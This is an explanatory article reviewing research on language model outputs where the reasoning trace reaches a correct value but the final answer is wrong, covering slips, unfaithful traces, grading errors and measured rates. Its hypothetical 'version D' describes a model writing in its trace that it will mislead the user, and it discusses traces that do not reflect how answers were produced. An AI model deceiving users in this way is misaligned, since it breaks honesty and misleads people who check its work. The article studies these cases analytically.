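# Correct reasoning, wrong final answer: slips, unfaithful reports and lies in language model outputs

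## What counts as correct reasoning with a wrong final answer

Most current language models write out some working before they answer a question that needs it. The working and the answer usually agree, but occasionally the working reaches the right value and the answer gives a different one. Researchers have found such outputs in arithmetic, logic problems and multiple-choice tests. Depending on the case and on who is describing it, one may be called a slip, a change of mind, a sign that the written working did not produce the answer, or a lie. The choice of description matters because people read the working to check the answer, and because some research datasets sort model outputs into honest and dishonest ones.

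Much of the confusion comes from outputs that look alike on the page. Take 487 × 305. Multiplying 487 by 5 gives 2,435, multiplying it by 300 gives 146,100, and the two add up to 148,535. There are at least five ways for a model to end up with a wrong answer on record:

- Version A: the working reaches 148,535, and the answer line reads 148,355.
- Version B: the working gives 2,435 and 146,100 but never adds them, and the answer line reads 147,535.
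- Version C: the working reaches 148,535, goes over the sum again, settles on 147,535, and the answer line repeats that.
- Version D: the working reaches 148,535, the model then writes that it will mislead the user, and the answer line reads 147,535.
- Version E: the working and the answer line both give 148,535, but the grading program picks out some other number.

A score sheet marks all five cases wrong in the same way. A and D are the only ones in which the working ends with the right value but the final answer differs, and they have little else in common.

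### The trace and the final answer

The trace, also called the chain of thought, is the model's working, and the final answer is the value the model gives once the trace is over. The term "chain of thought" comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, in which Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed models a few worked examples before the real question. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The solution shows that the cans hold 6 balls, then that 5 + 6 = 11, and ends with the answer. Models that saw such examples wrote steps of their own, and the largest ones solved many more word problems. When the researchers had the model put its reasoning after the answer, it did only about as well as with no reasoning.

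A model generates the reasoning trace and the answer line in the same way. It works in tokens, which are short strings of characters, so a six-digit number often takes several. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats the process. No separate routine copies the last number of the trace into the answer line. When 148,535 is already in the trace, the model will usually give high probability to the tokens that spell it again, but the rest of the text also affects those probabilities, including the question and whatever the user has said.

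Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, measured attention, the mechanism that weights earlier tokens when a model computes the next one, in three small reasoning models on grade-school word problems. In correct solutions, the attention of the answer tokens moved forward along the trace in an orderly way and kept returning to a few places, such as the problem's constraints and the conclusion. Annotators checked 200 solutions from one model and found this pattern in 159 of 171 correct solutions and 3 of 26 wrong ones. They disagreed on the other three. This is a correlation, and some of the wrong solutions presumably had wrong traces, so it can't show that disorderly attention causes wrong answer lines.

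In the 2022 experiments, the steps and the answer appeared in one reply. Reasoning models, which developers train to work at length before they respond, split the output into parts. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) write this output as M(x) = (T, G, y), where the model M takes a prompt x and produces a thinking draft T, an optional explanation G in the reply, and a final answer y. The product running the model may show T to the user or hide it. If the reasoning is in the reply, a user can see 148,535 directly above the final answer of 148,355 and catch the error, but not if the reasoning is hidden and only the final answer is visible.

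Both arrangements are in use, sometimes for the same model. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) compared Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B with Gemma-4-31B-it. Qwen3-32B has a thinking block that can be switched on or off, and GPT-OSS-20B puts its reasoning in a separate channel. Gemma also has native thinking, but they turned it off and prompted the model to reason inside the reply.

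G comes before the final answer, so any reasoning in it is also part of the trace. Suppose the hidden draft ends on 148,535, and the visible explanation then adds the partial products again and gets 147,535. This is version C, because the reasoning changed its result along the way. Someone who reads only the draft will wrongly think the answer contradicts the reasoning.

### Where a trace ends up

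To tell whether an answer departs from a trace, one must first identify the trace's conclusion. The trace conclusion is the last value presented in the trace as the answer to the question, as in "so the product is 148,535". Values that are only mentioned or tried out don't count. Xiong and colleagues use a function called ANS to extract the conclusion explicitly stated in a stretch of text. Li and colleagues use a second language model that reads the trace without the question or the correct answer, and returns either a conclusion or "N" for none.

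Here c is the trace's conclusion, y is the final answer and a is the right value. A mismatch is a case where c and y differ, and the interesting mismatches have c = a and y ≠ a. Version A qualifies. Version D does too, although the model plans to print 147,535, because the trace still gives 148,535 as the product of 487 and 305.

Clear examples of version A exist outside arithmetic. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) had models evaluate chains of logical operators, some under invented names. On chains of seven operations, Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors. In all 31, every written step was right and the last step came out as "True", but the declared answer was "False". When the researchers put each trace into a new conversation and asked what value the last step had computed, Claude gave the right value all 31 times, so the model could extract the correct value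 from the text. *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (2026) reports a smaller finding of the same sort for DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3. Some replies contradicted their own traces, and in every such case the trace's conclusion would have been correct.

A looser rule is to count any trace in which the right value appears. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025), a study of Japanese riddles, uses this rule. It classes an item as a "verification failure" if the final answer is wrong and the correct one appears literally in the thought log before the answer line. The judge's instructions in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) are close to this rule, assigning an error to the "overthinking" category if the model finds the correct answer at any point and doesn't commit to it. Both rules group versions A and C together, and a rule about literal appearance also counts values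 that the model only mentioned as possibilities. This is a serious weakness in multiple-choice tests. *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* found that both its models mentioned all the options throughout their reasoning and decided only in the final lines, so the right option would appear in nearly every trace whatever the model had concluded.

Version C is a revision, in which the trace reaches the right value but then drops it and concludes with a wrong one, which the final answer repeats. Here c = y, and both are wrong. The answer follows from the reasoning, which is where the error occurs. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes traces that repeat the same count in nearly identical passes, sometimes reach the correct value, and then drop it.

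But the form of a revision doesn't show why the model made it. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), researchers gave a model a student's wrong answer and asked it to write reasoning that would lead to that answer. In one case the model correctly derived 18, then altered the computation to get the student's answer, 36. The resulting text resembles version C, although the model wasn't honestly rechecking its work.

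Version B is an incomplete derivation. Every written step is correct, but the trace never states the final value, so c doesn't exist and the final addition is left to the answer line. Whether such cases count as mismatches has a large effect on the measured rate. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tested three-digit multiplication. One of their worked examples is 487 × 305, with partial products 2,435, 0 and 146,100. Their template has a line for each partial product but none for the sum. They found correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer in 44 per cent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's outputs and 16.6 per cent of GPT-4's. They report that the answer step had either failed to gather the intermediate results or added them up wrongly. Those are failures to finish the calculation, since the trace contained no correct conclusion for the answer to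 contradict.

In one example printed by Bao and colleagues, GPT-4 multiplied 858 by 624. It got the three partial products right but wrote their sum as 533,392 instead of 535,392, then gave 533,392 as its answer. Bao and colleagues treat the written sum as part of the answer. Under the definition used here, it belongs to the trace, so the reasoning contains an ordinary arithmetic mistake that the final answer faithfully repeats.

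In version E the model has done nothing wrong, but a program that takes the last number in a reply will read 305 from "The product is 148,535, which is 487 × 305". Length limits cause similar scoring errors. When Rao and colleagues allowed 256 tokens per reply, GPT-4o scored 44 per cent on one of their operators. With 2,048 tokens it scored 100 per cent, because the lower limit had been cutting replies off before they were finished. Of the 697 incorrect traces in *A minimal probe of task modeling*, 55 belonged to cases where the answer was missing from the visible reply. Some of those integers appeared only in the reasoning channel, and others were lost because of formatting.

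### The four combinations

Once a trace has a conclusion, it is right or wrong, and so is the final answer. That gives four cells.

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trace conclusion right | Ordinary success. Version E belongs here, whatever the grader recorded. | **The subject: a right conclusion, then a wrong answer. Versions A and D.** |
| Trace conclusion wrong | A right answer after wrong working. | Ordinary error. Version C belongs here. |

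Version B does not fit in the table because it has no trace conclusion. Bao and colleagues and Li and colleagues both draw up tables of this shape, but Bao's sorts traces by whether the written steps are correct, and Li's by what the trace concludes. A trace with two correct partial products and no sum counts as correct in Bao's table and gets an "N" in Li's. Their figures for the top right cell therefore measure different things.

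The opposite case, wrong working and a right answer, shows how loosely the two can be connected. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct solutions and found that two had reached the answer by coincidence through faulty reasoning. The rate was far higher in Bao and colleagues' experiments on six-digit addition, where 74 per cent of GPT-4's outputs had errors in the digit-by-digit steps but ended with the correct sum. GPT-4 got 99.6 per cent of such sums right without any working, so it evidently had another way to reach the answer.

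A right answer after flawed reasoning sometimes has a mundane explanation. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted* (2025) describes models that guess a true-or-false answer before writing any reasoning, and others that calculate a slightly wrong number but still pick the right option because it is nearest. Models also don't always ignore their flawed reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models recovered from deliberately corrupted reasoning even when the researchers had removed the question and left only the corrupted trace.

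If a model can give the right answer despite a wrong trace, it could presumably also give a wrong answer despite a correct trace. This is one possible cause of a mismatch, and it is quite different from miscopying a digit.

### Accuracy, consistency, faithfulness and honesty

Discussions of these outputs tend to conflate four properties. An output is accurate if its final answer is correct. It is consistent if its final answer matches the conclusion of its trace. It is faithful to the degree that the trace reflects the process that produced the answer. It is honest if the model believes the answer it gives.

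A language model's beliefs are usually defined by its behaviour, as the answers it gives consistently when the prompt contains no reason to answer otherwise.

Versions A and D are both inaccurate and inconsistent. If the plan stated in D drove the answer, D is dishonest but faithful, since the trace records what the model went on to do. Version A is hard to call dishonest, because its transposed digit had no purpose behind it. Version C is consistent and inaccurate, and it may be honest. So inconsistency can't be used to test honesty in either direction.

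Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to judge from the text alone. Rao and colleagues call the traces before their 31 wrong answers faithful because the reasoning is correct and only the output step fails. But nothing in those traces explains why the model answered "False". Bao and colleagues use separate terms for a trace that conflicts with the answer and a trace that conflicts with the true reason for the answer, though they argue that both faults can come from the same source. Whether version A is a lie also depends on how one defines lying, which philosophers dispute.

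### Why arithmetic, and what a written value proves

Arithmetic makes this easier to study. Anyone can compute the right answer without asking a model or an expert, and a short program can check each step and find where the correct value, 148,535, first appears. A model is also unlikely to match the answer by luck, because there are 900,000 six-digit numbers, whereas a four-option question lists the right answer among its choices. The type of error can suggest its cause. The answer 148,355 has two digits swapped, which suggests trouble writing the number out, while 147,535 is exactly 1,000 too low, which suggests a faulty addition.

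Arithmetic may well understate how often reasoning and answer mismatch in other tasks, because the answer to a calculation is normally the last step of the reasoning. Li and colleagues examined cases where Qwen3-32B first gave up a correct answer after a user pushed back. The reasoning trace still reached the correct answer in about half of these cases on multiple-choice questions and in 32 per cent on grade-school maths, though the maths figure rests on only 25 cases.

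The number in the trace is also only limited evidence of how the model reached its answer. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model" but added that fully characterising the computations behind an answer remained an open question, as it still does. In an artificial experiment reported in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained models on traces swapped between unrelated maths problems. The models answered 82 per cent of familiar-looking problems correctly without ever writing a valid trace. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) gives evidence that models often settle on an answer internally and then keep writing plausible steps. Replacing the text of those later steps left accuracy essentially unchanged.

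Multiplication is a clearer case than most of a model's answers depending on its written reasoning. When Bao and colleagues replaced the numbers in GPT-3.5-Turbo's multiplication traces with random digits, accuracy fell from 45 per cent to zero. Doing the same to addition traces barely changed accuracy.

A correct 148,535 in the trace is thus good evidence that the model's computation reached that value. It is weaker evidence that the model believes it, in the behavioural sense, because one trace is one sample. If the same model answers 147,535 most of the time when asked plainly and repeatedly for 487 × 305, then the wrong answer line is a better guide to what the model believes than the correct value in the trace.

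## How often it happens and how it is counted

Published rates of correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer range from zero to 44 per cent. Some of this variation comes from real differences between models and tasks. The rest depends on what researchers count as correct reasoning, which total they divide by, and whether a program reads the answer correctly. In one large 2026 test of engineering calculations, the strongest models gave wrong answers of any kind less than two per cent of the time, so their rate must also have been below two per cent.

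### An early reading of 50 wrong solutions

Wei and colleagues randomly sampled 50 wrong solutions by Google's LaMDA 137B model to problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They sorted the solutions by the change needed to make the reasoning correct. Four needed only an arithmetic correction, eight had wrong numbers in otherwise sound equations, eleven lacked one step, and 27 needed substantial rewriting. None of the 50 had correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer line.

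In the printed examples, the answer line repeats the conclusion of the reasoning. Asked about 3 rose bushes with 25 roses each and 8 thorns per rose, the model wrote that 3 × 25 × 8 = 300 and answered 300. The solutions that lack a step are not cases of version B, the incomplete derivation, although they resemble it. In one, a recipe has 20 instructions, a second has twice as many, and the question asks for the total. The model calculated 40 for the second recipe and stated that 40 was the total. The reasoning reaches a conclusion, though a wrong one, and the answer matches it.

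The true rate could be above zero even though the sample of 50 wrong answers contained no cases. If six per cent of LaMDA's wrong answers had followed correct reasoning, a sample of 50 would still include none of them about one time in twenty. LaMDA also solved only 14 per cent of GSM8K problems, so its reasoning had usually gone wrong well before the answer line.

### The counts for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4

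The most detailed count comes from Bao and colleagues, who tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. These models are now several generations old. The tasks were addition, multiplication, GSM8K, and three collections of logic problems (ProofWriter, FOLIO and LogiQA). Each arithmetic setting had 500 problems. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so the models picked the most probable token at each step.

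The researchers checked the arithmetic traces by having GPT-3.5-Turbo turn the written steps into equations and comparing these with the correct ones. For the other tasks, two of them checked 200 outputs per task by hand and agreed on 96 per cent of the 100 outputs they both checked. The table gives percentages of all outputs.

| Task | GPT-3.5-Turbo: correct trace | GPT-3.5-Turbo: correct trace, wrong answer | GPT-4: correct trace | GPT-4: correct trace, wrong answer |
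|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit addition | 2.6 | 0 | 25.4 | 0 |
| Three-digit multiplication | 88.6 | 44.0 | 97.0 | 16.6 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 0 | 94.5 | 0 |
| ProofWriter | 26.0 | 0 | 64.0 | 0 |
| FOLIO | 45.5 | 0 | 63.0 | 0 |
| LogiQA | 34.0 | 1.0 | 62.0 | 0 |

Multiplication is the only task with a substantial rate of wrong answers after correct reasoning. Most of those cases are incomplete derivations, because the template left the sum to the answer line. In the other tasks there is less to get wrong because, as Bao and colleagues point out, the answer step is straightforward.

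The standard for a correct trace also changed between tasks. A multiplication trace counted as correct if its partial products were correct. In the tasks that people read by hand, a trace counted as incorrect if it failed to deduce the right answer, so an incomplete derivation was classed as bad reasoning. If the researchers had applied that stricter rule to multiplication, most of the 44 per cent would have moved out of this category. The difference between 44 per cent on multiplication and zero on GSM8K is therefore partly due to the change in standard.

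The zero counts also differ in strength as evidence. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote a correct addition trace only 13 times in 500, so only 13 of its answers could have contradicted one. On GSM8K it wrote 152 correct traces and contradicted none of them, which is still compatible with a true rate of about two per cent.

Bao and colleagues replaced the model's own reasoning with a perfect version to measure how much error the answer step causes by itself. On multiplication, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy rose only from 45.4 to 63.8 per cent, and GPT-4's from 85.8 to 92.0 per cent. On GSM8K, both models reached 100 per cent. The results probably differ because the supplied multiplication stopped at the partial products, as the template does, whereas a GSM8K solution ends with the number the question asks for. GPT-3.5-Turbo copied a finished result correctly 500 times out of 500 but often failed to add three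 numbers in the answer line.

Even when given perfect GSM8K reasoning, weaker models made mistakes. Llama2-7B-Chat got 20 per cent of the answers wrong, and Llama2-70B-Chat got 9 per cent wrong. If that reasoning included the final number, these failures are much closer to version A, the miscopied answer, than anything in the multiplication results.

Results from prompts with worked examples are further evidence that the sum was the obstacle. Two examples raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's multiplication accuracy to about 65 per cent. Adding perfect reasoning to the examples raised accuracy by at most four more points, and with four examples it made no difference. Roughly a third of the answers were wrong however good the partial products were. With no working at all, the model got 54.2 per cent right, compared with 45.0 per cent with the template and no examples.

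### Three rates from the same table

There were 500 multiplication problems, so the percentages convert into whole outputs.

| Three-digit multiplication | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct trace, right answer | 223 | 402 |
| Correct trace, wrong answer | 220 | 83 |
| Wrong trace, right answer | 2 | 6 |
| Wrong trace, wrong answer | 55 | 9 |

For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the 220 outputs with a correct trace and a wrong answer can yield three quite different rates:

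- 220 of 500 outputs, or 44.0 per cent, is how often a user would meet such a case.
- 220 of the 443 outputs with a correct trace, or 49.7 per cent, is how often the answer step fails when it has correct steps to work from.
- 220 of the 275 wrong answers, or 80.0 per cent, is how much of the model's error comes from failures of this kind.

For GPT-4, failures after a correct trace make up 16.6 per cent of all outputs, 17.1 per cent of outputs with a correct trace and 90.2 per cent of errors. GPT-4 does far better on the first two measures, but these failures are a larger share of its errors.

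This happens because GPT-4 improved more at writing correct traces than at giving the right answer after them. From GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4, outputs with both a wrong trace and a wrong answer fell from 55 to 9, while outputs with a correct trace and a wrong answer fell from 220 to 83. The ratio of the second kind to the first therefore rose from four to just over nine. If a model never made a mistake in its traces, the share of its wrong answers that followed a correct trace would be 100 per cent, even if it got only one answer line in a million wrong.

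Even when a high share of a model's wrong answers follow correct steps, such errors may be rare. In Rao and colleagues' study, all 31 of Claude Sonnet 4's errors followed correct steps, a share of 100 per cent. To know how often a user would see such an error, we also need the number of questions the model answered.

### What the answer depends on

Bao and colleagues also tested whether the answer depends on the trace at all. They treat each output as three variables: the instruction Z, the trace X and the answer Y. They change one of the first two while keeping the other fixed, and measure how far accuracy moves. For a change to the trace, the average effect is

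ATE = E(Y | Z, do(X)) − E(Y | Z)

where E is the average accuracy and do(X) means that the researchers set the trace themselves. They swapped in either perfect reasoning or reasoning with altered content, such as random digits. To test the instruction, they kept the trace and either reworded the prompt, for example by addressing the model as a chef or a detective, or added a remark suggesting a wrong answer. If accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount, they concluded that the variable affects the answer.

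The two yes-or-no results give four possible structures. The researchers applied the tests to four models on six tasks, making 24 pairs.

| Structure | Does the trace affect the answer? | Does the instruction affect it directly? | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No | 4 |
| Common cause | No | Yes | 5 |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Isolation | No | No | 5 |

In a causal chain, the instruction shapes the trace, which alone determines the answer, as when a person works carefully through a problem. Under a common cause, the instruction produces the trace and the answer separately, so the trace is more like an explanation for an answer the model would have given anyway. In a full connection, both the instruction and the trace directly affect the answer. In isolation, changing the instruction or the trace doesn't affect the answer, which may come straight from the question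 or be a guess.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's multiplication was a full connection. Even with perfect reasoning, a suggested wrong answer lowered its accuracy from 64 to 49 per cent, so the trace wasn't the only influence on the answer. GPT-4's multiplication was a causal chain, since neither rewording nor a suggestion changed its accuracy significantly. It still gave a wrong answer after 17 per cent of its correct traces. Evidently, an answer can depend on a correct trace and still be wrong when the trace leaves a sum undone. GPT-4's failures look more like addition errors than answers that came from something other than the trace.

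Bao and colleagues argue that common-cause tasks should show the most inconsistency between trace and answer. Addition fits this prediction, with 65 per cent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's outputs inconsistent and an even larger share of GPT-4's. But every inconsistent output had a wrong trace and a right answer. The causal structure may predict that the trace and answer won't match, but it doesn't predict which will be wrong.

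The classification is also cruder than it looks in the table, because it relies on a significance test, and the result of that test depends on the number of problems. Altering the reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 4.9 points on 204 FOLIO problems, which counted as no effect, but a smaller drop of 4.0 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo on 600 LogiQA problems counted as an effect.

### Counts for newer models

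The best recent evidence on calculation comes from *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of engineering problems whose latest results cover eleven models, most of them from 2026. A program generates each problem along with a correct derivation that includes every intermediate value, called a milestone. Each model answered 2,250 problems once, with no user arguing back.

For the four weakest models, up to 25 per cent of wrong answers came after a derivation that reached every milestone. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 98.7 per cent overall, and most of its few wrong answers also followed such a derivation. This resembles GPT-4's multiplication, where the better model makes fewer errors but a larger share of them come after sound working.

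A response can reach every milestone without reaching the right conclusion, though. A milestone counts if the response states a value within 0.5 per cent of it, while the final answer normally has to be within 0.2 per cent. If the right value is 1,000 and both the derivation and the answer give 1,003, the response reaches the milestone but fails on the answer, even though it is consistent. The check also doesn't test what a number refers to, so a coincidental match counts. It covers only the reply, so it misses anything in a separate reasoning channel.

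Even so, the results set an upper limit on the rate. Of the 11,250 responses from the five strongest models, 126 were wrong and 68 partly wrong. If all of these had followed a correct conclusion, the rate would be 1.7 per cent. The real rate must be lower, because 38 of the wrong answers were within 0.2 per cent of the right value and failed only because the question prescribed the digits. The limit is higher for weaker models, the lowest-scoring of which, gpt-oss-20b, got 80.8 per cent.

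Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, tested whether the rate varies with language. They gave six models multiple-choice questions, mostly on history and government, in English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Ukrainian and Korean. They translated the non-English responses into English, removed the final answer, and had Llama-4-Scout choose the option that the reasoning supported. They counted a trace as inconsistent if Llama-4-Scout chose a different option from the original model or found the reasoning inconclusive.

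Over roughly 66,000 responses, the inconsistency rate in English ranged from 0.9 per cent for Qwen3-32B with thinking on to 3.1 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B. In Korean it ranged from 8.5 to 13.3 per cent. The rates were much higher among wrong answers, at 3 to 13 per cent in English and 18 to 28 per cent in Korean.

These figures include correct answers that the reasoning didn't support. Multiplying each model's error rate by the inconsistency rate among its wrong answers gives the share of all responses in which the answer was wrong and the trace didn't support it. That share was between 0.4 and 1.7 per cent in English and between 3.4 and 6.5 per cent in Korean. These are upper limits on how often a trace reached the correct conclusion and a wrong answer followed, because some traces may have been inconclusive or pointed to another wrong option.

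How far the figures can be trusted depends on the judge's reliability. Ovalle and colleagues compared it with people on only 24 items, and it chose the same option on 62.5 per cent of them. Two human annotators agreed with each other 80 per cent of the time. Either those 24 items were unusually difficult or the judge often misreads ordinary traces. If it does often misread them, an estimate of one or two per cent means little. Translation errors might also inflate the Korean rates. The researchers had a native speaker check 30 translations from Spanish, two of which had errors, but they report no such check for Korean.

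All these figures are for plain questions, so they shouldn't be pooled with Li and colleagues' rates under user pressure or with rates in image-and-text models trained on answer rewards.

### When a program reads the wrong answer

When the true rate is this low, errors by the programs that extract the answers can easily produce more apparent cases than errors by the models. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared human readers with a program that takes the last number in the response. On GSM8K, the human readers marked 95.5 per cent of Claude 3 Opus's answers correct, while the program marked 80.2 per cent correct. For GPT-4 Turbo Preview, the figures were 95.2 and 89.8 per cent.

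If the program never marked a wrong answer right, about 77 per cent of the answers it marked wrong for Claude were right. Most of these had extra information after the answer, and a few gave 24.0 where the key had 24. The reasoning in these responses will usually have been correct too. A researcher who combined this program with a good check of the traces could have reported a mismatch in around 15 per cent of Claude's responses, nearly all of them version E, where the only error is the grader's.

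The size of the problem varies a great deal with the model. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that, depending on the multiple-choice test, pattern-matching programs failed to find any answer in 0 to 3.6 per cent of responses from the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma-3 and in 66 to 99 per cent of those from the smallest EuroLLM. Comparing mismatch rates between two such models would mostly show which one follows the requested format.

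A program that extracts final answers from model responses can still pick the wrong number even if it nearly always finds one. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.1 per cent of GSM8K responses were unparseable. But when its other extraction rules fail, the method takes the last standalone number, and almost any response contains one. The useful figure is how often the extracted number differs from the response's final answer, and measuring that requires someone to read the responses.

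*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports a check of its answer-extraction program on 500 responses. The program extracted an answer from 98.7 per cent of them, with a false positive rate of 0.9 per cent. This is accurate enough to compare overall scores, but an error of about one per cent is as large as the mismatch rates in question. The accuracy figures also exclude unparseable responses, the largest group of which gave several contradictory answers. Some of these may have been real mismatches, which the exclusion would hide.

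Fixing the extraction can introduce the opposite bias. In *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024), a language model re-read only the responses that a simple program had marked wrong, so regrading could only raise the score. It recovered many right answers in unexpected formats. The simple program also occasionally gave undeserved credit. If the right answer was 2 and the response said that Sally bought 9 dolls on day 2, the program took the 2. A second reader that sees the whole response might also give undeserved credit to version A, by taking 148,535 from the working and overlooking the 148,355 on the answer line.

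Grading errors are also more common among the answers marked wrong, which are the ones a count of mismatches starts from. Gull and colleagues built the grading program in *EngTrace* carefully, but experts who reviewed its grading disagreed with it in 11 of 86 readings (about one in eight) where it had marked an answer incorrect, compared with 6 of 166 where it had marked one correct.

### When a judge misreads the trace

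Determining which answer the reasoning reached is harder than extracting the final answer. *GEMS* (2026) marks the reasoning on a GSM8K problem as sound if the right value appears at least three times in the thinking block. This rule can count version C as correct reasoning, as can other rules that look for the value anywhere in the trace. It would also reject a trace in which 148,535 appears only once, at the end. The test is even less reliable for small numbers, because an answer such as 5 may appear several times for unrelated reasons.

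Formal checkers can also accept flawed traces. The checker in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* verifies that each step uses the right quantities and correct arithmetic, but not that it uses the right operation. A trace that multiplies two numbers where it should add them can therefore pass as valid and be mistaken for correct reasoning with a wrong final answer.

Language-model judges make less predictable mistakes. In one example from Ovalle and colleagues, a model considers where population growth has been fastest. It rejects option A on the grounds that Africa doesn't have the lowest economic growth, argues for option D, and answers D. The judge returned A as the conclusion of this reasoning. Since the judge sees the question and the options, it may have answered the question itself instead of identifying the trace's conclusion. Its instructions also told it to infer the most likely conclusion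 even when the support was weak or confused, which encourages it to find a conclusion in a trace that has none.

Sometimes the judge doesn't have the actual trace. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* notes that some providers show only a paraphrased summary of the hidden reasoning. A summary may present an unfinished calculation as a firm conclusion or leave out the point where the model changed its answer.

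Judges usually shouldn't see the final answer, so researchers remove it from the trace first. If they also remove the sentence "so the product is 148,535", a complete derivation becomes incomplete. Under Ovalle and colleagues' rule, an inconclusive trace counts as inconsistent whether or not the answer was right.

Some responses are marked wrong because they reach a length limit before giving an answer. Of the 697 incorrect traces in *A minimal probe of task modeling*, 140 kept rechecking the same result until the token budget ran out. If the right value appears somewhere in such a trace, a lenient judge will record correct reasoning and the grader will record a failure, although the model never gave an answer that could contradict its reasoning. In *EngTrace*, 99 of GLM-5.3's responses were empty because they hit the output limit. When Gull and colleagues counted only responses that stated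 an answer, GLM-5.3 moved from seventh place to first.

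## Slips: a failure in the last step

Once grading errors are ruled out, the simplest explanation of a mismatch is that the model had the right value and got the last step wrong. Psychologists call this kind of error a slip when a person makes it, and they have worked out how slips differ from other errors. Most of their account also applies to language models, although the word "slip" seems to presuppose that the model intended something.

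### Slips and mistakes

Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as an action the person did not intend. He examined about 1,000 incidents, including one in which someone counting pages at a copying machine went from 10 to "Jack, Queen, King", having recently played cards. Norman classified slips by where they arise on the way from intention to action. A person may misread the situation, as when typing text into an editor that is waiting for commands. A familiar habit may take over, a step may drop out, or the right action may come at the wrong moment. He left out errors in choosing goals, making decisions and solving problems.

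The psychologist James Reason called those other errors mistakes. His *Human Error* (1990), quoted in the University of New Mexico's *The “Science” of Human Error*, defines a mistake as a failure in judging what to aim for or how to achieve it, and a slip as a failure in carrying out a plan. Reason counts such failures as slips "regardless of whether or not the plan which guided them was adequate", so miscopying a wrong result is a slip too, although people often shorten the definition to a right plan wrongly executed. The slips that matter here are those that follow a correct result.

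Reason's later chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* contains an objection to applying any of this to a language model. He classifies an event as an involuntary action, not an error, if there was no prior intention to act. Nobody has established that language models intend anything, so perhaps they can't slip.

Norman's theory offers a way to avoid this problem. He equates an intention with the highest-level "schema" in an action, the unit of organised knowledge that activates the lower-level ones. Something other than a conscious wish can fill that role. In a model's output, the conclusion of the reasoning trace and the request for a final answer together determine what the answer line should contain. A slip is then a failure to give the answer that the reasoning reached, where the wrong answer serves no aim.

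Researchers already separate planning from execution in models without settling whether models have intentions. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common words. At each turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total without writing any reasoning. The researchers had supplied both the plan and the knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first total right almost every time. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

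This functional definition applies only if the trace has some influence on the answer. If the model would have given the same answer whatever the trace contained, the error is not a slip.

### How the last step goes wrong

In the most common failure on record, the model leaves the final addition to the answer line, as in most of the multiplication errors that Bao and colleagues counted. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) describes two types of error that leading models make when they add two long numbers without written steps. In a misalignment, the model shifts one of the numbers sideways. In a close-carry error, it carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. Together, the two types made up 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's errors, 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For example, a model that shifted 2,435 one place to the left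 in 2,435 + 146,100 would get 170,450. A close-carry error can't occur in this sum because no column adds up to 9 or 10.

Close-carry errors mostly behave like independent random events. If a sum has n close-carry columns and the model gets each one wrong with probability p, it gets them all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With five such columns and p at 2 per cent, that is about 90 per cent. These errors are failures of execution, so Reason's definition covers them, even though an incomplete derivation isn't a mismatch.

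A model can also make a mistake when copying a finished number. If it copies each digit of 148,535 correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the others, it copies the whole number correctly with probability 0.999⁶, or 99.4 per cent. About one answer in 167 would then be wrong after faultless reasoning. The chance of an error grows with the number's length. Sinha and colleagues give the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s as ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the chance of getting one step right. At 0.999 per digit, a model would have an even chance of copying about 693 digits without error.

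The assumptions behind this are rough. If the model handles 148,535 as two tokens of three digits each, it has two chances to go wrong, not six. Errors aren't always independent either. When Sinha and colleagues put more wrong totals into a model's earlier turns, the model made more errors in later turns. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not.

*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that neither the usual training objective nor the way software picks tokens guarantees an exact copy. In practice, copying failures are rare. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a check of 100 responses from each of nine models at each of three ranges of number size. Out of 900 responses per range, the check found no copying errors in the lowest range, two in the middle and seven in the highest.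 Four of those seven came from Qwen 2.5 7B, and GPT-4o made none.

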